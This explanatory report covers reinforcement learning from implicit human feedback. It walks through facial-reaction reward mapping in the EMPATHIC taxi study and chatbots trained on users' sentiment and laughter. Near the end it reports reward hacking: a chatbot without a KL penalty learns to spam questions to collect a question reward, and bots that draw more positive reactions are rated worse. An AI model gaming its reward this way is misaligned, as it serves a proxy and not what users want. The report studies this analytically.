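# Learning from implicit human feedback: facial reactions and dialog signals as reward

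## What implicit feedback is and what it could tell a machine

People scowl at a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa, or mutter at an automatic door that stays shut. They seldom mean to teach the machine anything, but their reactions suggest that they wanted it to do something else. Machine learning researchers who study learning from implicit human feedback try to use such reactions to improve a system's behavior. They have tried this with faces, as in the EMPATHIC framework of 2020, and with text, as in the chatbots that Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained on how people responded in conversation.

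*Implicit feedback* is a person's reaction that carries information about how well a system is doing but is not meant to teach it. *Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a vote, a label or a trainer's correction. The difference is intention, so a smile is implicit feedback when someone watching a robot smiles spontaneously, but explicit when an experimenter has asked for smiles as a form of praise.

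Both kinds of feedback can be used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent (any system that acts) learns from numerical rewards. The agent chooses its actions according to a rule called a *policy*. A *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent learns to make the total as large as possible over time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward function. Most of what people want from machines comes with no score, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from the difficulty of writing a reward function that always leads to the desired behavior. The alternative is *value learning*, in which a system infers what people want from evidence so that it can act on it, without anyone writing the goal by hand. In the version described in LessWrong's *value learning* entry, the agent starts with a set of possible goals, assigns a probability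 to each, and updates the probabilities based on what it observes.

"Implicit feedback" has had other meanings. In web search it usually means clicks. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of students searching with Google and compared their clicks with other people's relevance judgements. The students favored links that Google had ranked highly, even when they had looked at a more relevant one. This made it hard to tell from a click how relevant a page was, though clicks could be used to judge with reasonable accuracy which of two results was better. In some robotics work the term covers brain signals. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used error-related potentials, electrical responses that scalp electrodes pick up when a person notices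 a mistake. A simulated robot arm received a reward of one minus the estimated probability of such a response, combined with rewards from the task.

In a third usage, implicit feedback means a trainer's silence. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues had people train a cartoon dog by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer tended to reward correct moves and do nothing after mistakes, so silence meant disapproval. Silence meant approval in six sessions, where the trainer punished mistakes and did nothing after correct moves.

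This report focuses mainly on reactions in people's faces and conversation. Clicks and brain signals also fit the definition above and are useful comparisons. A trainer's silence is not implicit feedback, because the trainer is teaching even while silent.

### The formal problem

Jeon and colleagues observe that people "leak" information about what they want, and they offer a general way to use it. If someone hits a robot's off switch in a panic, for example, their method treats this as a choice between the robot stopping and the robot carrying on. Jeon and colleagues assume that people choose roughly rationally, meaning that the probability of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward, at a rate β that represents how rational the person is. The robot can then infer the reward from the choice and conclude that what it was about to do was very bad.

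A scowl fits this scheme less easily, since people do not normally pick a scowl from a set of options for the outcome it will bring. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use a looser formulation that needs no choice at all. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in which each action affects what happens next. The process has six parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, d₀, γ⟩:

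- S is the set of states, the situations that can arise.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T gives the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state.
- R is the reward function.
- d₀ gives the probability of starting in each state.
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step.

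Cui and colleagues then replace R with Rᴴ, the reward function of a human H, which the agent never observes. They add Xᴴ, the set of possible observations of that human (a few seconds of video of a face, for instance), and an observation function Ξ, which gives the probability of each observation x given what the agent has done so far and the human's reward function. The goal is still to collect as much reward as possible, now as measured by Rᴴ. The setup resembles a partially observable decision process, except that what the person wants is hidden instead of the state of the world.

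If the agent knew Ξ, it could learn by Bayes' rule:

P(Rᴴ | x, behavior) ∝ Ξ(x | behavior, Rᴴ) × P(Rᴴ)

A possible reward function gains probability to the extent that it made the observed reaction likely. For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner drives onto a rug, and its owner is equally likely to want the rug cleaned or left alone. Owners who want it left alone frown 60% of the time, and those who want it cleaned frown 20% of the time. One frown raises the probability of "leave it alone" from 50% to 75%, and a second, independent frown raises it to 90%. If both kinds of owner frowned equally often, the robot would learn nothing from a frown. If the robot had the two percentages reversed, every frown would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

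So nearly everything depends on Ξ, which the agent isn't given either. It can't infer Ξ from reactions alone, because a frown fits an owner who dislikes what the robot did just as well as one who frowns when pleased. Some other source has to establish what the person wanted on at least some occasions. EMPATHIC does this by paying observers according to the agent's success.

Reactions also do not line up with the agent's time steps, because a person may wince before a crash they see coming or a second after it. Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ stays fixed but let the reactions change as the person's understanding of the task and the agent changes. An observer may wince at the first crash and watch the tenth with a blank face, even though they want the tenth no more than the first. The "states" in the formulation therefore include the task and anything about the person or the surroundings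 that affects how the person reacts.

### Earlier work with people who knew they were teaching

EMPATHIC grew out of research in which people trained agents deliberately. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), by Knox and Stone, who later worked on EMPATHIC, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches an agent play Tetris or try to get a car up a hill, and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent uses these presses to learn a model Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval action a will earn in state s. After each press, it compares its prediction with the trainer's feedback and corrects the model slightly. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

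TAMER looks no further ahead than that, on the assumption that a trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects before judging it. When the trainer presses nothing, the model stays unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. Trainers without technical knowledge taught agents good policies this way, in fewer games than algorithms that learned alone. The trainers knew they were teaching. Knox and Stone began their Tetris instructions by telling participants that they would train a learning agent, then suggested strategies, such as heavily rewarding a wanted move when it finally appeared.

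Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, used facial expressions to reduce how often a user had to press a button to correct an agent. In a simulated task based on prosthetic arms, the agent had to choose the grip its user preferred for an object. Pressing the button gave the agent a penalty of −5 and made it choose again. A camera tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the agent learned to predict future penalties from their positions. In the hardest version, where every object was new, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times with this method and 623.6 times with a comparison agent that learned without the face data. The comparison agent did better when there were only two grips to choose from.

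The gain is large, but it comes from a single well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. The agent also learned less than one might infer from the figures. Its only inputs were the positions of the facial points and a constant term, so it had no information about the grip or the object. It learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased and then to move forward. This works with any object, but the agent has learned only to recognize approval, so it can't tell which grip the user prefers once the user looks away.

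Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment, described in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spent up to 15 minutes training a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario, and 498 of them provided usable data. The researchers told about half of these that the agent would learn from their happy and sad expressions as well as their key presses, but only the key presses trained it. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of family or friends in the same room.

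Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to tell from a two-second clip of the face, centered on a key press, whether the person had pressed "good" or "bad". Guessing would be right about half the time. On people whose faces had not been in its training data, the network did better in every group:

| | Not told that faces would count | Told that faces would count |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
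| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

Li and colleagues attribute the extra four or five points to visitors exaggerating their expressions when they believed their faces counted. Competition added seven or eight points. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the recorded key presses with the network's guesses. In three of the four groups, the agent did only a little better than with random feedback. In the group whose faces were easiest to read, it reached a game score of around 10, compared with around 20 when the simulation used the true sign of every press.

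All these people knew that they were teaching. The closest thing to implicit feedback in the museum came from visitors who had heard nothing about faces and saw no leaderboard, and their faces were the hardest to interpret. But the network analyzed even these visitors' expressions at the moment they pressed a key to judge the agent, so the expressions accompanied a deliberate judgment, which someone who is only watching a machine may never make.

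A teacher who wants to be understood will make signals clear and time them well, so a system that reads teachers accurately may do much worse with bystanders. Teaching also takes effort, and people stop making it. Key presses in the museum rose early in the session and then fell sharply. Cui and colleagues therefore told their participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research. They believed their system was the first to attempt learning from people who had not been told to teach or react. But feedback can still become deliberate while a system is in use, because a person who realizes that a machine is learning from their face may start to frown as a way of instructing it.

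### What reactions offer, and what would have to be true

Implicit feedback is attractive for value learning because it can supply more evidence than explicit feedback can. Giving a rating interrupts what the person is doing and adds to their mental load, as Candon (2024) notes about robots that learn from explicit feedback. Reacting takes no extra effort, because people react whether or not a machine is learning from them. Reactions can arrive many times a minute, whereas a rating typically comes once at the end, if at all. They also come from people who would never give a rating, and whose wishes a system trained on volunteers' ratings might miss. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used conversations between the public and a deployed chatbot without asking anyone to label them.

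Reactions may also reveal preferences that people would not think to state. Kim gives the example of a robot arm reaching across a cluttered table. Most people would want it to keep well clear of the objects, even if that meant taking a longer path, but few would think to write that into a reward function. Cui and colleagues propose using implicit feedback to complement explicit feedback, not replace it. They expect implicit feedback to be less informative per minute and perhaps harder to interpret.

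Whether the supply is worth having depends on four conditions, which are best put as questions to the evidence.

1. **Do people react?** Someone with money at stake and nothing else to look at may show a good deal. Someone who is cooking dinner while the robot works may show nothing.
2. **Can a system read the reaction?** A smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Some expressions last less than half a second, and the cause may be something else in the room.
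3. **Does the reaction track what the person wants?** A system could identify amusement perfectly and still go wrong, if people laugh at a robot's failures as readily as at its successes.
4. **Does this link survive once a system is trained on it?** A reaction that went with good behavior in the recorded data may come apart from it when a system learns to produce whatever draws the reaction. Pang and colleagues, who used signals such as the length and sentiment of users' replies, found that some of them could also make undesirable outputs more common. People may change as well, since anyone who knows that a machine adapts to their face can put on an expression to steer it.

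## Learning a reward from facial reactions

EMPATHIC (Evaluative MaPping for Affective Task-learning via Human Implicit Cues) works in two stages. First, people watch an agent perform a task whose reward function the researchers already know, and a neural network learns to predict the rewards from the people's faces. Then an agent uses the network's predictions to work out a reward function it has not been given. Cui and colleagues call the network a *reaction mapping*. It receives only face and head movements, not information about the task, so in principle it could work for other tasks.

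### Training on a task with known rewards

Cui and colleagues recruited 17 people, most of them computer science students, to watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. Each participant began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned $6 for every passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. At the end, participants exchanged their chips for a gift card of the same value. Because participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, the researchers could label each reaction with the reward that had probably caused it.

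The researchers also tried to make participants care about the taxi and to surprise them. Participants chose their own vehicle, but the choice affected only its appearance. The taxi drove badly by design. After each pickup or crash, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. At every step it had a one-in-ten chance of choosing again, so it might turn away from a passenger it had almost reached.

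The program OpenFace measured facial muscle activity and head position in each frame of video. The researchers converted the head positions into frequencies of movement, which helped to detect nods and head shakes. From a short stretch of these measurements, the network produced three probabilities, one each for +6, −1 and −5. Reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. But predictions were best when the stretch started at the event, so the final network did not use reactions from before it.

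With only 51 recorded sessions to train on, the network could easily have memorized them. To discourage this, two of the researchers watched the videos without seeing the game and marked every smile, pout, frown, raised eyebrow, nod, head shake and eye-roll. The network then had to predict these marks as well as the rewards.

### Inferring an unknown reward

In the second stage, the taxi knows that passengers, roadblocks and parked cars are worth +6, −1 and −5 in some order, but it doesn't know the order. There are six possibilities, and it starts by giving each the same probability. Whenever it picks up or hits something, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

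P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

Here m is a possible ranking of the objects, q is the event and x is the observer's reaction. The reaction mapping supplies P(q | x, m). For example, if a ranking puts parked cars at −5, P(q | x, m) for a crash into a parked car is the probability that the mapping gave to −5.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the taxi hits a parked car and the observer frowns. The mapping gives a probability of 50% to −5, 30% to −1 and 20% to +6. The taxi then picks up a passenger and the observer nods. This time the mapping gives 60% to +6 and 20% to each of the other rewards. The six rankings change as follows:

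| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the frown | After the nod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 17% | 25% | 14% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 6% |

After two reactions, the taxi assigns a 67% probability to passengers being worth the most, but it is less certain whether roadblocks or parked cars are worse. It now drives in a way that roughly maximizes reward under the most likely ranking. It treats nods as evidence about the reward and does not try to produce them.

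### How well it worked

Six of the researchers first tried the network's task themselves. Each watched part of one session from every participant, with colored shapes hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three objects by the person's reactions. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (chance) to 1 (identical). Their average was .209, which means they put about 60% of the pairs of objects in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the six scored .569, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one to beat chance by a statistically significant margin. One did worse than chance. The faces held enough information for one viewer to rank the objects fairly well, but most of the researchers could not extract much of it.

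The researchers tested the network on one session per participant that they had held out from training. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = .0024, where p is the probability of doing at least this well by guessing). Without the gesture marks, the result was weaker but still significant (p = .0207). In a separate comparison on sessions the researchers had ranked themselves, the network generally did badly on the same participants as they did, which suggests that some people's faces revealed little about how the objects ranked.

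Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, Cui and colleagues recruited ten friends as new observers for a live test and ran the sessions at home. The friends were unpaid and had not practiced driving the taxi, and the researchers suspect that both made the results worse. The taxi updated its estimates and changed its driving as each friend watched. It outscored a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, but a random policy is easy to beat once an agent has learned to pursue passengers. In seven sessions, the likeliest ranking at the end was one that led to the best driving, compared with about three expected from guessing. The taxi assigned a high probability to such a ranking in only three sessions.

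The last test used a real robot arm that put objects from a table into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants watched it, earning $2 for each can and losing $1 for anything else. The arm's movements unfolded more slowly than the taxi's crashes, so the researchers simplified the network's output to a single score for how positive a reaction looked and averaged it over each episode. They then pooled the scores across viewers and ranked eight episodes. The ranking agreed well with the money earned in each episode (tau = .70, p = .034). But pooling makes the task easier, and a robot at home may have only one person's reactions to use.

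Cui and colleagues tested the mapping live with new people on the old task, and on a robot with familiar people on a new task. They never tested it with a stranger watching an unfamiliar task, which is the situation a robot sold to the public would face.

### What the network did not learn

Paying observers let the researchers check the network's predictions, but it also fixed what the observers wanted. The study recovered a reward function that the researchers had written themselves. Someone watching a robot clean the kitchen may want it to be both quick and quiet, and no score shows how much each matters to them. EMPATHIC's results do not establish that facial reactions could reveal such a trade-off.

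Even in the taxi game, the reactions gave limited information about events. Frowns tended to begin about a second and a half after bad events, and nods after good ones. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but did not distinguish good events from bad, although several earlier studies had treated every smile as approval. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 also looked much alike. In simulations with the recorded reactions, the agent had the most trouble correcting a strong initial belief that roadblocks were worse than parked cars. An agent that can only tell good from bad could still make poor choices when every option has some drawback.

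Cui and colleagues also tried to predict whether an action was the best one available, how much better or worse it was than the alternatives (its *advantage*), and how much reward would follow in the long run. These quantities would have been more useful, because people can approve of a plan before it produces any reward. Every attempt overfitted. The network learned the training data but did no better on new data than always predicting the average. They suspect the labels were part of the problem. Two moments a fraction of a second apart look almost identical on video, but the value of the taxi's action may have changed between them. Pickups and crashes are easier to label because they are usually well separated in time.

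### Reactions outside the experiment

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied people who had more distractions than the taxi's observers. They put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people in 39 interactions. The robot made 43 errors, such as failing to load a coffee capsule, and people reacted to 42 of them. This is encouraging for the first condition, that people react at all, especially since people used their phones in 38% of the interactions.

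Their reactions were harder to interpret. The table compares how people behaved in response to errors and during the rest of their time with the robot:

| | In response to errors (% of 43 errors) | At other times (% of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

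The columns have different denominators, so the similar figures for laughter do not mean that people laughed equally often in both situations. An interaction lasted more than five minutes on average, while the first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds. Laughter was probably much more common per minute after errors. But people also laughed when nothing had gone wrong, so a robot could not safely treat a laugh as negative feedback. Grimaces were a more reliable sign of an error, but people did not grimace after four errors in five.

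People also reacted late, on average 18.8 seconds after an error first became visible, with wide variation, so a system that checked only the first few seconds after each error would miss many reactions. The near-perfect reaction rate came from human coders who went through the recordings and knew where the errors were. Stiber and colleagues did not test whether a program could find the same reactions.

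*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested a program on 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After replying to each of the robot's remarks, the person pressed a button to show whether the remark had seemed like a mistake. The researchers therefore knew which mistakes each person noticed, whereas most earlier studies relied on outside judges or assumed that people noticed every planned error.

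The best program did no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.48, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same type of network scored 0.78 on short clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could recognize obvious confusion. Seventeen human raters watched 20 of the conversation clips without sound. They identified half of the mistakes and classified 56% of the clips correctly, while answering "no mistake" every time would have been right for 70%. They also showed no agreement with one another.

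The software is probably not to blame, since people failed too. Many participants apparently noticed a mistake and kept a straight face. Janssens and colleagues suggest that the button may have given them another way to react, or that they stopped signaling to a robot that never responded. The mistakes also had no consequences for them, whereas the hallway customers were waiting for a drink. Dropping a capsule is a more visible failure than giving too much detail about a recipe, so the two studies are compatible. They suggest that how much people show on their faces depends heavily on the type of error and what is at stake.

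### Why faces are hard to read

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of adults in different cultures, children, and people blind from birth. They concluded that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to infer an emotion from a facial movement. Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. People also scowl when concentrating. A robot that relied on scowls would therefore miss most anger and sometimes mistake concentration for displeasure.

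Even professional actors vary in how they express the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analyzed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers also judged the same photograph differently when they knew the scenario. The straight faces in the recipe conversations may have another explanation. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that whether an emotion shows depends on the harms and benefits, over evolutionary history, of displaying it to others.

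EMPATHIC avoids part of this problem because its network maps facial movements directly to rewards, without labeling emotions. The method still relies on a scowl going with the same rewards in a new setting as in the old one, whether or not it signals anger. Barrett and colleagues found that the meaning of facial movements varies between situations, individuals and cultures, and the taxi study's participants were all between 18 and 28.

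One possible remedy is to train on the person who will use the system. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people watching videos of humans and robots failing, along with ordinary videos for comparison. Small infrared cameras on a neckband filmed each person's chin and cheeks, and a network reconstructed the whole expression from the footage. A second network told reactions to failures from reactions to ordinary videos with 65.8% accuracy on people who weren't in its training data, compared with about 58% for always answering "ordinary". When the researchers trained the network on 5% of one person's data and tested it on the rest, accuracy rose to 84.7%. With OpenFace and a normal camera, the corresponding accuracies were 60.6% and 78.8%.

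The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers picked the 5% at random from the recordings, so the network may have trained on one moment of a smile and been tested on the next. A fairer test would use reactions to videos left out of training.

Knowing the person also doesn't reveal what they are reacting to. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), the robotics researcher describes a woman who looked confused and upset while playing Space Invaders with an artificial teammate. The woman had just lost her first life, but her expression looked like criticism of the teammate. Candon started studying implicit feedback partly because of EMPATHIC, then found that using it alone was "just so hard" and began combining it with explicit feedback.

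### Using a reaction as a reason to ask

The most successful system so far uses a similar combination. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that watched and listened to its human partner while they assembled a bench or packed boxes together. If the person's face or an offhand remark suggested a problem, and the robot had moved in the last three seconds, it paused and asked a question such as whether everything was going to plan. The person could also report an error directly at any time.

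Fourteen people used this system, and another 14 used a version that relied on direct reports. The full system caught every error that its users noticed. It was also about two seconds faster on average, taking 9.0 seconds versus 11.2 in assembly and 4.8 versus 6.7 in packing. Facial reactions and remarks led to 38.5% of the detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing, and the rest came from direct reports. Facial reactions alone led to about 23% and 46%. The face-reading model was trained on a different assembly task and not on packing, so the packing result is the best evidence here that such a model can transfer to a new task and new people.

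The perfect detection rate depended on people speaking up. The researchers also do not report how often the robot asked when nothing was wrong, though participants tended to see such questions as helpful. When the robot asks, misreading a frown wastes only a few seconds, because the person's answer corrects the mistake. An agent that learns from faces alone would add the same misreading to its estimate of what the person wants. The robot also had an easier task than EMPATHIC's taxi, since it only had to detect that something had gone wrong, not infer a reward function.

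All these systems need a camera pointed at someone's face. Cui and colleagues warn that companies could record reactions without consent to make advertising or political messages more persuasive. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its transparency rules, which require operators to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, began to apply in August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpone the stricter duties for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, until December 2027.

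## Learning a reward from how people respond in conversation

People show how they feel about a chatbot's replies in the conversation itself, so recording their reactions doesn't require a camera. They write "haha", thank the bot, complain or stop replying, and the log records each reaction alongside the bot's previous message. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) computed rewards from such logs and used them to retrain a chatbot. An earlier version of the study, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), used less data and a different starting model.

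The researchers trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations and put them online. People chatted about whatever they liked and could click arrows to vote individual replies up or down. These votes are explicit feedback, so the same logs can be used to compare votes with reactions. The interface also displayed the emotion software had detected in the user's messages, so some users may have realized that the system was analyzing their reactions.

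### Turning a chat log into numbers

Jaques and colleagues wrote about 30 scoring rules by hand. These are the main ones:

| Signal | How the researchers scored it | Whose words count |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DeepMoji, a model trained to predict the emojis in tweets, gives probabilities for 64 emojis. The score is their weighted sum, with higher weights for happier emojis. | The user's (a separate rule scores the bot's) |
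| Laughter | Number of strings such as "ha" and "lol" | The user's |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's answer | The user's |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, shared out among the bot's replies | Both |
| Similarity | Shared words, or closeness in meaning according to a language model | Both |
| Questions | 0.5 for a question word such as "how", and 0.5 for a question mark | The bot's |
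| Repetition | Minus the number of repeated words | The bot's |

The rule for conversation length gives the most reward to the replies just before the user left, even though one of them may have driven the user away. In a conversation of N turns, reply number n receives N × γ^(N−n) points, where γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.5 and the conversation lasts ten turns, the ninth reply receives 5 points and the fifth receives about 0.3.

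EMPATHIC learned from data which facial movements went with which rewards. Jaques and colleagues decided in advance that laughter was good and repetition bad, then checked these choices against the votes. For the 2020 version, they kept eight rules that gave higher scores to upvoted replies than to downvoted ones. Conversation length failed this test because upvoted replies did not come from longer conversations. They also set the rules' weights by hand, trying three sets and chatting with the resulting bots to see which behaved best.

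In the final mix, the user's sentiment and laughter together carry 20% of the weight, similarity carries 30%, and the other 50% depends on the bot's words alone. For example, a bot can earn the reward for asking questions however the user responds. The combined reward is therefore a weak test of implicit feedback. Bots trained on a single signal provide a better test, but even those comparisons are not fully independent of explicit feedback, because votes helped to select the signals.

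### Why untried replies look too good

Jaques and colleagues wanted to test their bots before releasing them to the public, citing the Microsoft chatbot that began praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release in 2016. They therefore used *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recorded interactions and cannot try anything new.

Their bot writes one word at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 20,000. It learns a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects if it adds word a to conversation s. The standard method, Q-learning, repeatedly moves this estimate toward

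r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the conversation after the new word, and the maximum covers every word that could come next.

Taking the maximum favors words whose value the network overestimates. Suppose three possible next words are all worth 2, but the logs contain few examples of them and the network estimates 1, 2 and 5. The maximum is 5. A bot learning online would try that word, receive about 2 and lower its estimate. An offline bot can't try the word to correct its estimate, and each update passes the error back to earlier words. With 20,000 words to choose from, the network is likely to overestimate some of them badly.

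More data does not reliably solve this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a simulated running robot's performance first improved, then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the drop.

To counter it, Jaques and colleagues made the estimates of future reward pessimistic. They computed each estimate five times, using dropout to switch off a different random part of the network each time, and the bot used the lowest of the five. If the logs cover a reply well, the five estimates should be close together, so taking the lowest changes little. For an unfamiliar reply, the estimates might range from 1 to 5, and the bot would use the 1.

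### Staying close to the pretrained model

The other remedy was a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the pretrained language model, the one that had learned from films and Reddit. The bot maximizes

E[r(τ)] / c − D_KL(q ‖ p)

Here τ is a sequence of words, and E[r(τ)] is the average reward over the bot's output. The trained bot assigns τ probability q(τ), and the pretrained model assigns it p(τ). The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over the bot's output, so it is large when the bot often writes things that the pretrained model would almost never write. The constant c, which the researchers set to 2, controls how much the reward counts. A larger c keeps the bot closer to the pretrained model.

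The best policy under this objective gives each sentence a probability proportional to p × exp(r/c). Suppose a friendly, ordinary sentence has a reward of 4 and a probability of one in a thousand under the pretrained model, while a garbled string of questions has a reward of 10 and a probability of one in a million. A bot that only maximized reward would always choose the garbled string. With the penalty and c = 2, the ordinary sentence gets a weight of 0.001 × e² ≈ 0.0074 and the garbled one 0.000001 × e⁵ ≈ 0.00015, so the bot chooses the ordinary sentence about 50 times as often. But a smaller c weakens the penalty, and at c = 0.5 the bot would choose the garbled string about 160 times as often as the ordinary sentence.

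The real bots behaved much like this. In a sample conversation, a user greeted the bot without the penalty, and it replied with a string of questions beginning "where did you get??". When the user agreed to talk, the bot asked more questions, including "where did you say to me?" It had learned to earn the question reward on every turn, and it made every reply as long as the system allowed. A bot with the penalty wished the user a great day, which the user called "very sweet".

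After chatting, people rated each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty. In the 2020 version, the bot with neither dropout nor the penalty scored 8.70, the bot with dropout alone scored 9.38, and the better of two bots with the penalty scored 12.18. In the 2019 ratings, dropout alone did not help (11.07, compared with 11.91 without it).

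Similar penalties later became common in training language models on human ratings. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) cites the 2019 version of the study and describes these penalties as the most common protection against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason for using them. But they are no longer universal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists large training runs that succeeded without one and argues that a penalty cannot fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

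A small divergence does not guarantee good behavior either. In an experiment in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), a language model with an imperfect reward and a strict limit on divergence used nearly all the divergence it was allowed to move toward empty replies. For the chatbots, the penalty could rule out gibberish but could do little to prevent replies that were fluent, pleasant and dull.

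### Are reactions better than votes?

Jaques and colleagues argue that implicit signals are a more practical source of reward because they are dense. Every user message has a sentiment score, whereas users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal, even though the researchers encouraged them to vote. The bot trained on votes did not receive more upvotes than the others.

The ratings offer less support for this argument than the 2019 results first suggested. The table gives average total ratings with 95% confidence intervals:

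| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded exchanges | 14,232 | 46,061 |
| People rating the bots | 90 | 80 |
| Trained on user sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Trained on user laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Trained on votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| Best bot trained on combined rewards | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |

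In 2019, the bot trained on sentiment beat the one trained on votes by 2.4 points. But it was the best of eight bots trained on single signals, so luck may have contributed to its lead. The bot trained on laughter did no better than the one trained on votes. In 2020, the sentiment and vote bots were practically tied. The 2020 paper still concludes that implicit signals outperform votes, partly because the sentiment bot scored slightly higher on the one question about quality (2.60, compared with 2.53), but the intervals are far too wide for that difference to mean much.

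The lead of reactions over votes may have disappeared because three times as many exchanges also brought more votes. But the researchers had also changed the pretrained model and recruited new raters, so comparing the two versions can't show which change was responsible. The two versions do support the more modest claim that reactions, collected at no extra effort to the user, were about as useful as votes.

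### More positive reactions, lower ratings

In both versions of the paper, people who talked to the chatbots preferred the pretrained model to every bot trained with reinforcement learning, whichever kind of feedback was used. The 2019 version reports in a footnote that training did not improve the quality ratings, and the 2020 version discusses the problem openly.

Yet the training had worked in a narrower sense, because the bots did draw more of the reactions that they were trained to draw. The 2020 figures for the pretrained model and the two bots with the KL penalty run in opposite directions. Votes and reactions are in standard deviations from the average:

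| | Total rating | Votes | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning (a variant with a softer maximum) | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The bot that drew the most positive reactions had the lowest rating and the fewest net upvotes of the three. The comparison covers only three bots, and the researchers give no intervals for the last two columns. Still, this is the result one would expect if a reaction stopped indicating what people want once a system had learned to produce it.

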